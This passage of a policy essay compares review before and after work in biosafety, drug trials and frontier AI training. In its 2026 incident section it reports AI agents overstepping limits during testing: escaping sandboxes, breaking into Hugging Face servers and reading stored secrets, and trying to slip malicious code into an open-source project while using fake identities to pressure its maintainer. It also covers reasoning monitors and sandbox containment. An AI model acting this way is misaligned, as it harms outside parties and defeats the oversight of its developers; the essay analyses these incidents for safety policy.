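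A government could also require insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, finds that this tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe the precautions they take. An insurer can inspect a laboratory's air filters, but would find it much harder to judge whether a company had trained a model safely. Such requirements may also keep out small organisations whose work is worth doing.

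The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make AI companies pay for disasters that would bankrupt them. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages based on that larger risk. This could work if minor accidents usually come before catastrophes, but it would do nothing about a catastrophe that came without warning. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that had not happened.

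### Harm that nobody can compensate

Defenders of prior approval reply that money cannot undo some harms. *Safety and Health Regulation* describes a case in which a railroad objected to mining that might make the ground under its trains subside. The court decided that damages after a derailment would be inadequate when lives were at stake.

Crawford's own history of drug regulation supports the defenders here. Until 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration could act against a drug only after it was on the market. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent. Hundreds of federal agents tracked down about 95 percent of it, but more than 100 people died, and Congress then required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The agents could collect bottles, but they could not have recalled a spreading virus or the downloaded weights of an AI model.

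Alexander is sympathetic to Whitney but adds that prior approval also protects researchers. A jury may be unable to tell a careful but unlucky researcher from a reckless one, especially when each side has hired experts. He argues that nobody would test new drugs if every death in a trial led to a lawsuit and there were no agreed standard of care. IRB approval provides that standard, even if it does so badly.

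Most of the critics would confine review to research that could do serious harm. Whitney would let boards ignore routine, low-risk studies and would let researchers appeal. Annas, who disagrees with Schneider about abolishing review boards, would exempt surveys and interviews of adults but send the most extreme medical research to a national board. Schrag points to Finland, where a national advisory board concluded that a social science project needs ethics review only if it has one of six features, such as a physical intervention.

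This is a much better position than abolition, but someone still has to sort the projects before they begin. Finland's test is fairly easy to apply, because a sociologist knows from the plan whether the study involves touching anyone. Under the federal gain-of-function policy, a virologist has to make a forecast instead, and a wrong one can let the experiment escape review.

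## Whether a hazard can be foreseen from a proposal

Review before work begins is useful only if a competent reader can find the danger in the plan. The experiments in the bird flu papers of 2011 were designed to test whether the virus could become more transmissible, so the hazard was clear from their aim. It was much less obvious in an Australian experiment on mice, a drug trial in London and a coronavirus study in Boston.

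### The mousepox experiment

In the late 1990s Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were looking for a way to control the mouse plagues that damage Australian grain. They wanted a contagious contraceptive, a virus that would make a female mouse's immune system attack her own eggs. They chose mousepox, which doesn't infect people, and added a gene they hoped would strengthen the immune reaction.

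The altered virus suppressed part of the mice's defences instead. It killed mice of a type that normally survives mousepox, and a vaccine that should have protected the animals worked in only about half of them. The team published the result in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. The virus was no threat to humans, but people feared that somebody might make a similar change to a virus that infects them.

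Someone reading the plan would have seen a pest-control project using a virus harmless to people in a contained laboratory. But Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, immunologists at the Australian National University, argued in the same journal later that year that the result "could have been predicted". Specialists already knew which defences a mouse needs to survive the infection, and earlier experiments suggested that the added gene would weaken those defences. On this view, a reader who knew this research and thought to ask could have foreseen the hazard from the proposal.

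The argument is fairly convincing for the naturally resistant mice. It is weaker for the vaccinated ones, whose deaths seem to have surprised even people who worked on the virus. Müllbacher and Lobigs also wrote after they knew the result. A fairer test would give immunologists a hundred proposals from the same years and count the predicted disasters that never happened, as well as the one that did.

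The US policy of July 2026 might not have flagged the experiment either. A committee would have had to see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a more harmful virus, which would have depended on whether a member had read those earlier papers. It would then have had to decide whether a mouse disease could seriously harm society.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, in a way no earlier medicine had. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis with it. The British medicines regulator and a research ethics committee approved a first trial in healthy people. On March 13, 2006, staff at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave the drug to six men and a placebo to two others.

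Within about 90 minutes all six who received the drug were ill. Their immune systems had released large amounts of signalling molecules, and several of their organs began to fail. All six survived after intensive care, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

The safety margin had looked wide to the reviewers because the men received one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Researchers at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control worked out only later why the monkeys were a poor guide. Some of the human T cells that respond most strongly to the drug carry its target, but the matching cells in those monkeys do not. The regulator found no error in manufacture or dosing that could explain the reaction, and attributed it to an effect in humans that the earlier tests had not predicted.

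The severity of the injuries was probably unforeseeable, but other parts of the danger were clear from the protocol. The drug worked in a new way, on a system that can amplify a small signal, and nobody had ever given it to a person. The protocol also allowed staff to dose the men about ten minutes apart, so the last man received the drug before the first became seriously ill.

An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, which reported in December 2006, focused on these features. It recommended that investigators choose the first dose of such a drug based on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in humans, and not only on what animals can tolerate. It also advised giving a new agent to one person first and waiting before giving it to anyone else. If the London staff had waited a few hours after the first infusion, they would probably have injured one man instead of six.

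A reviewer could have asked for that delay without any idea of what the drug would do. Critics of early review tend to overlook this argument for it. A committee that can't predict a particular harm may still recognise that the investigators can't either, and insist on a plan that limits the damage from a surprise.

### The Boston University study

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid they had made from Omicron and the coronavirus strain that circulated in early 2020. They wanted to know why Omicron caused milder disease than the earlier strain. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice they infected, which were of a type bred to be very vulnerable. Newspapers reported that figure with alarm.

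This time the university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the experiments, but the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, had not. Emily Erbelding, an official there, told the health news site STAT that the university should have informed the institute first, and that the work was not clear from the grant application or the progress reports. The university replied that it did not have to inform the institute, because it had paid for the experiments itself and NIH money had supported only tools and techniques the laboratory used.

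The two sides also disagreed about whether the hybrid was more dangerous than existing strains. It was slightly less deadly than the early strain, which killed all the mice of this type, but far deadlier than Omicron, which killed none. The university preferred the first comparison, and many critics preferred the second. Both are accurate, so a rule based on whether an experiment will make a virus "more harmful" cannot be applied until someone specifies which strain to compare it with.

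So the local proposal revealed the experiment and most of what a reviewer needed. Better scientific foresight would not have helped the institute, because it read the funder's copy, which did not reveal the experiment.

### When several boards read the same protocol

Well-known cases can't show how often reviewers judge a proposal's hazards correctly. One indirect test is to give the same protocol to several institutional review boards (IRBs). If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can say which.

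Review boards often disagree about the same proposal. Goldman and Katz (1982) reported that 22 university boards applied ethical and scientific standards inconsistently to the same three flawed protocols. In McWilliams and colleagues (2003), 31 boards reviewed one genetic study of cystic fibrosis and rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Green and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk observational study to 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Thirty-one sites sent it to a full board, ten used a faster procedure, one exempted it and one refused it as too risky. Two sites chosen at random would have treated the study the same way only about 56 percent of the time.

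Some of that variation comes from local procedure. The variation is harder to excuse when Shah and colleagues (2004) surveyed 188 board chairs about ordinary medical procedures on healthy children. For an allergy skin test, 23 percent of the chairs called the risk minimal, 43 percent called it a minor increase over minimal and 27 percent called it more than that. Two chairs picked at random would agree just under a third of the time, about as often as if each had chosen among the three answers at random. Doctors have performed allergy tests for generations and know their effects. The chairs were disagreeing about how to classify a familiar risk, which should be much easier than forecasting an unfamiliar one.

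In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, described a test of commercial institutional review boards (IRBs) in which the right decision was to reject the proposal. Its staff invented a company and a surgical gel with several features that regulators consider high-risk, then submitted a fake trial to three boards. Two rejected it, and a member of one called it the riskiest thing the board had seen. The third approved it unanimously. Two out of three is better than critics of IRBs might expect, but a sponsor can keep looking for a board that will approve its trial.

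None of this measures whether boards protect people. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies that evaluated American IRBs and found much about the boards' membership, speed and inconsistency, but no good evidence on whether they made participants safer. In January 2023 GAO was still recommending that federal officials work out how to measure that protection. It is difficult to measure partly because, when a board changes a protocol, nobody runs the original version to see who would have been hurt.

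### Three projects in five years

Before the present policy, the US government had a special review for the most dangerous virus research at the proposal stage. Under a framework the health department adopted in December 2017, funding agencies were to refer a proposal to a departmental panel if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a virus or other microbe that was probably highly transmissible and highly virulent, and whose transmissibility or virulence someone had increased.

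By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects. Two came from laboratories already known for the bird flu work of 2011, so the panel had little need for a screening system to find them.

Perhaps there were very few such projects, since the funding agencies turn down many proposals and a virologist who expected years of delay might choose a different experiment. But GAO's 2023 report on the framework gave a reason to doubt that agencies referred every such project. The health department had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so each agency's staff had to decide how likely an outcome must be before they referred a proposal. GAO recommended that the department set one.

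The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the expert panel set up after the Fink report, found a different gap the same year. It considered the definition too narrow because an experiment could make a microbe dangerous even if it was not both highly transmissible and highly virulent to begin with. It also wanted to end blanket exemptions for work on vaccines and disease surveillance, and wanted investigators and their institutions to look for hazards before the funder did. The government took up several of these ideas in 2024 and again in 2026.

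A broader definition catches more projects only if the people applying it read it the same way. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists met in Reno, Nevada, to discuss the 2024 policy, which the government rescinded before it was fully in use. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) report in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* that participants supported the policy's goals but couldn't tell which research it covered. One asked how people could implement a policy without knowing its scope, and others expected two institutions to interpret the same rules in opposite ways. The participants may have been unusually frustrated, since the organisers invited them rather than choosing them at random, but their job was to advise scientists on what to report.

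### When nobody flags the project

In all these systems, somebody has to notice a project before anyone can review it. The 2017 panel saw only what funding agencies referred, and the agencies knew only what applicants had written. The attestations required since July 2026 make the investigator's answer more formal, but the process still begins with that answer.

If investigators flag a fraction f of dangerous projects, and reviewers recognise a fraction r of those they receive, the system catches f × r of all dangerous projects. With invented figures of 40 percent for f and 80 percent for r, it catches 32 percent. A better committee that recognises 95 percent raises the total only to 38 percent, while persuading investigators to flag 80 percent doubles it to 64 percent. The real f is unknown because there is no record of the dangerous projects that nobody flagged.

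The two fractions are probably linked as well. An experiment that doesn't look dangerous to the scientist who designed it may not look dangerous to a committee either, so the projects that investigators miss are likely to be harder than average for a committee to recognise as hazardous. The mousepox team, for example, was trying to develop a contraceptive for mice and would have had no reason to flag the project.

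Dishonesty is a smaller part of the problem than it might seem. The Boston scientists told two local bodies what they planned, and the university believed it did not have to tell the funder anything more. Status may matter too. Earlier research that Gillum and colleagues cite found that senior investigators often resist safety requirements, and a junior biosafety officer may hesitate to tell a famous professor that an answer on a form looks wrong.

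British law required a regulator and an ethics committee to review every trial of a new drug, so TGN1412 was reviewed regardless of whether its sponsor thought it was dangerous. An applicant can say whether a drug has been given to humans before without having to predict its effects. Life-science rules could use more factual triggers like this, such as any genetic change to a virus from a listed family, but they would bring in many harmless experiments and, like the lists the government dropped in 2026, miss microbes that nobody had listed.

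### What a developer can predict before training

A frontier training run is too big to overlook, but its developer has trouble recognising the danger in a model that doesn't exist yet.

Developers can predict one thing very well. During pretraining a model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure how well it guesses, engineers take text it has never seen and note the probability p that it gave to each token that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

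L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) said the company had accurately forecast the model's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from much smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also forecast how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a programming test. The report said some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a reasoning task where larger models had been getting steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

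A language model's loss is a poor guide to its particular skills. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. Nobody could have predicted from the rise from 40 to 47 percent that the later model would produce new theorems.

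One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on some dangerous piece of knowledge, and that a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, a large improvement. The overall loss would fall by only 0.00002, which no one would notice.

Long tasks add another difficulty, because steady improvement on the individual steps produces a sudden jump in how often a model completes the whole task. If a task has 50 steps and a model must get every one right, a model that is 90 percent reliable at each step finishes about 0.5 percent of attempts. At 95 percent reliability it finishes 8 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 61 percent.

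Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued from examples like this that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because the scoring is all-or-nothing, and that a test with partial credit would show them growing smoothly. This helps a forecaster who knows which steps to measure. But some hazards are themselves all-or-nothing. A computer network attack that fails at the last step does much less damage than one that succeeds, however smoothly the attacker's skills have been improving.

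Post-training makes the forecast even harder, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing the base model's loss.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that developers should use the loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

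Two days later METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

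A forecast made in 2025 from the old line would have been badly wrong within a year. A developer needs almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, so anyone preparing safeguards would have much less time than the old line implied.

People disagree about the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, objects that METR should first have considered a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining and, when it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and it may flatten again. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which suggests that the cause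 isn't entirely specific to OpenAI. The shape of the curve might also be a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

The loss has also tracked other measures of ability poorly, which is the bigger problem for a hazard review. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up during that period on three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2026 the loss dropped steeply, but two broad indices of capability, one from Epoch and one from METR, showed no matching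 change.

On December 5, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this. According to Techkoll, they suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to reason, and that getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. The hypothesis fits the earlier period well. For it to hold in 2026, either OpenAI's models must have gained less from long reasoning just as their prediction was improving, or the indices must miss something. The second possibility deserves some weight, given what the models did in mathematics that year.

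### A limit based on prediction loss

Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on the loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, says the limits could loosen as human abilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, identifies Pachocki's perplexity measure as the suggested yardstick.

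The proposal for common limits on training assumes that developers cannot foresee every hazard. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki on the abilities that might appear at the next level: "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Developers may not be testing for them yet. A capability threshold for biological weapons does not protect against a danger that nobody has identified. A limit on general ability might, because it would make developers stop at a fixed point and check for dangers, including ones they had not predicted.

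Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing its data, and agreed that the loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using the loss as a limit.

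The first is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures, which set the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
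| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The second drawback is that a developer could easily cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes the objection that changes to the training method can make the loss look worse while the model stays just as able. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing numbers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 100, a company that divides it into 100 tokens reports 1.0, and one that divides it into 130 reports 0.77. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly said that such adjustments were easy. Deliberate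 cheating is harder to fix, although Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

Kaplan's third objection is that if companies may not improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's company has a commercial interest in the matter, as OpenAI did, but the incentive is real. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods and then move quickly once the limit rose.

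These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but all except the last require a trained model, so a reviewer can't learn much from them before the run begins. Loss is the one quantity a developer can forecast from small experiments beforehand, and it is a poor predictor of what the finished model will do.

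A reviewer of a planned training run is therefore in a similar position to the ethics committee that read the TGN1412 protocol. The forecast may look reassuring for reasons that turn out to be irrelevant, but the reviewer can still decide how far the developer may go before stopping to test. During pretraining, the developer could stop when the loss reaches a set limit. Reinforcement learning would need stops based on computing power or time instead, because the model may become dangerous while the loss stays the same.

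## Whether review before release comes too late

Critics of late review think it fails because, by then, either the harm has already happened or nobody can realistically refuse release. They think this even when reviewers can't foresee a hazard from a plan, which seems a sensible reason to wait until there is something to examine. In 2026, AI developers supplied a lot of evidence about harm that happens before review. The best-documented fight over refusing release is older and concerns bird flu.

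### Harm during testing and training

In each of these incidents, an AI model went beyond its permitted limits while a developer or a government institute was still training or testing it.

| Incident | Stage | Date (2026) | Harm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Internal evaluation | From July 11 | Agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, in OpenAI's own systems | 8 days |
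| Claude Mythos 5 acts against a real software project | Evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute | Late July | 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations; no resulting harm, according to the institute | Apparently a few days; the institute noticed on July 28 |
| An OpenAI agent reaches the internet again | Training and evaluation | September 20 | Queries to a public chatbot; no known damage | At most 5 days |

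In July, OpenAI was running several of its models through a very difficult hacking test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting the outside world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out and attacked other companies' systems to look for answers to the test, although nobody had told them to. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The harm came from a step in a hazard review, because OpenAI was running the test to learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need before deployment.

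An OpenAI security alert on July 19 led to the discovery, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. An agent had first got onto the internet without permission 54 days before the alert, on May 26. An internal team saw some of this behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and removed exposed credentials, but the leaders in charge did not realise how far the behaviour went. The agents were back on the internet on July 8, the day the rebuilt system was ready.

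This case suggests that earlier review is not enough. People who could have stopped the test looked at the agents' activity twice before the break-in. After the first look they let the test continue, and after the second the company restarted it.

A review before public release would have made no difference either. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the break-in, so that model would never have reached such a review. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, had already passed one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes it as the company's latest publicly available model, but OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards for the test.

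OpenAI had put its strongest protections around the finished product. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since staff have learned from the incident what to look for. Still, a day's warning would probably have been enough to stop the test.

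A reviewer could have insisted on those monitors before the test began. The same reviewer might have noticed that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and asked what a very persistent model would do with a task it couldn't finish. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to each other. As with the TGN1412 drug trial, a reviewer could have asked useful questions without predicting what would go wrong.

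The UK AI Security Institute's incident came from a single cybersecurity challenge, which its staff ran 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, about 8 percent, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The institute described the testing as routine, and its purpose was to make the public safer. The maintainer had not agreed to take part.

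Other developers found incidents too. Anthropic traced four to cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In mid-August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) noted that OpenAI's July incident was the only one recently reported in which a model had escaped a closed test. In the others, the model already had internet access, by design or by accident. Checking the connection before each test would catch the accidental connections. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox but didn't know about the flaws the agents found.

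OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring on August 18, and about a month later an agent escaped again. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent was working on an information-search task and should have had no internet access. OpenAI published an account within five days and paused training of its most advanced models for the second time. The known harm was trivial compared with July's, and the quick disclosure may mean that monitoring had improved. But the public record could be incomplete. Kahn adds that Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend. OpenAI has also acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

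Defenders of late review can fairly reply that a dangerous model could do far more damage with millions of users than it did in these tests. That is a strong reason to keep reviewing models before release, but a review at that stage comes too late to help a company whose servers a model has already broken into.

### The weeks of internal use

After a model behaves well in testing, the company may use it internally for weeks before releasing it to the public. OpenAI decided on August 7 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so a model that might be that dangerous existed inside the company for at least 27 days. The gap was longer for some older models, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test about seven months before launch.

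If employees use a new model as a coding agent before its release, it may read and change the company's own software, including the systems that monitor it. A model that deceives its users could cause trouble there even if it had no outside customers.

OpenAI has since required models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A period of restricted use follows before a model becomes more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

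The new gate is a clear improvement for internal use, but it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during testing. Testing a model requires running it, so the tests themselves depend on strong containment. This supports the advice of Campos and colleagues to build that containment before the final training run.

### What the law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The technology news site The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption leaves testing like OpenAI's outside the Act. On that reading, a company could run a dangerous model in a poorly secured sandbox for months and have no obligations under the Act, provided it never offered the model to anyone.

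The argument is strongest for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, since OpenAI had no plans to release it. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, because developers of the most capable models on the market have continuing duties to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A lawyer could still argue that a version with reduced safeguards, which no customer could buy, was a separate research project.

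The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, such as a hospital trying out diagnostic software. This exception would be hard to apply to a test that turned into a real attack because the sandbox failed. Other laws still apply, but criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

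The exemption makes sense if a model can hurt people only after someone offers it to them. European lawmakers wanted to regulate products without burdening research, and until recently a model in a laboratory posed little danger to anyone outside it.

American lawmakers may leave the same gap. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026 and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the problem. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The draft probably excludes such attacks because it dates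 from July 13, before anyone had disclosed the break-in.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one project at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 seldom infects humans, but it had killed about 60 percent of the people with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, but the experiments suggested that it might acquire that ability.

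NIH had funded both teams. Its reviewers had judged the proposals' scientific merit, and local committees had checked how the laboratories would contain the virus. But no rule required anyone to examine the proposals for possible misuse, although the Fink committee had called for such reviews years earlier.

The first serious discussion of misuse took place when the work was finished. By September 2011 Fouchier's team had submitted a paper to *Science*, Kawaoka's team had submitted one to *Nature*, and Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the manuscripts. In December the board made its first request of this kind, recommending that the journals publish the general conclusions but withhold the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

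The board had no power to enforce this. The journals agreed to wait, but wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. Officials struggled to do so, partly because of export controls. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

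The board reconsidered both papers, in revised form, on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Some of the reasons for the reversal were good. The revised version of Fouchier's paper made it clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, which many people had misunderstood. Board members also heard that health officials could use the details to look for similar changes in wild viruses. But another reason was that there was no workable way to share the papers selectively, which had nothing to do with how dangerous they were. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did.

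The Dutch government had a stronger power because its review before release was binding. It told Fouchier he needed an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in April.

If the details had looked as dangerous in March as they had in December, the board might have stuck to its request, and the journals might have gone along with it. But even a firm refusal would have achieved less than a refusal to fund the work, because the board could protect only the details. The altered viruses had existed for months by then and could have escaped in an accident. Everyone who followed the news also knew that such a virus was possible, and that knowledge alone would help someone who wanted to make one.

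The government seems to have reached the same conclusion. On the first day of the March meeting, it issued a policy requiring funding agencies to look for dual-use dangers in the projects they supported.

### Publication without a journal

In 2012 the board at least had two editors to negotiate with. Most biologists then released their results through journals, so an editor could hold up a paper for months. Many now post their papers online as preprints before a journal has reviewed them. The main preprint server for biology, bioRxiv, opened in 2013. Its screeners look for plagiarism and material that might endanger public health, but they usually decide within a few days, which leaves little time to consult a security specialist.

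The Boston University team released its hybrid coronavirus study as a preprint in October 2022. By the time NIH officials publicly asked why nobody had told them about the experiment, anyone could download the methods. A journal editor could then have removed a hazardous detail only from the journal's version. Authors can withdraw a preprint, but bioRxiv normally keeps the original available alongside the withdrawal notice, and readers may already have saved copies.

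Late review stops a dangerous paper only if every possible outlet refuses it. Suppose an author would try five outlets, each with a 90 percent chance of rejecting the paper. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the paper gets out about four times in ten. More generally, when any one of several parties can act alone, the one that most underestimates the danger tends to decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

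A paper that alarms one editor will probably alarm the next, so real outlets don't decide independently. But journals keep submissions confidential, so an editor may not know that another has refused. In 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, after two other journals had rejected the paper. Critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. The journal's dual-use committee had judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. That judgment is defensible, but a committee that disagreed could not have prevented publication elsewhere.

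Reviewing projects at the funding stage has a milder version of this weakness, since a rejected scientist can apply to another funder. But finding another funder is much harder than finding a website to post a paper on, and a scientist who can't fund an experiment has no results to publish.

An AI company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines has more control over release than a journal editor has over publication. Nobody else can release the same model, so the company can prevent its release by refusing. If the company publishes the weights, it loses that control as completely as the author of a preprint does.

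### How long outside testers get

An outside tester needs enough time to build a case against releasing a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have made public. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the entries mostly quote companies' and evaluators' own reports. Among the testers, SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour.

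| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | 1 week |
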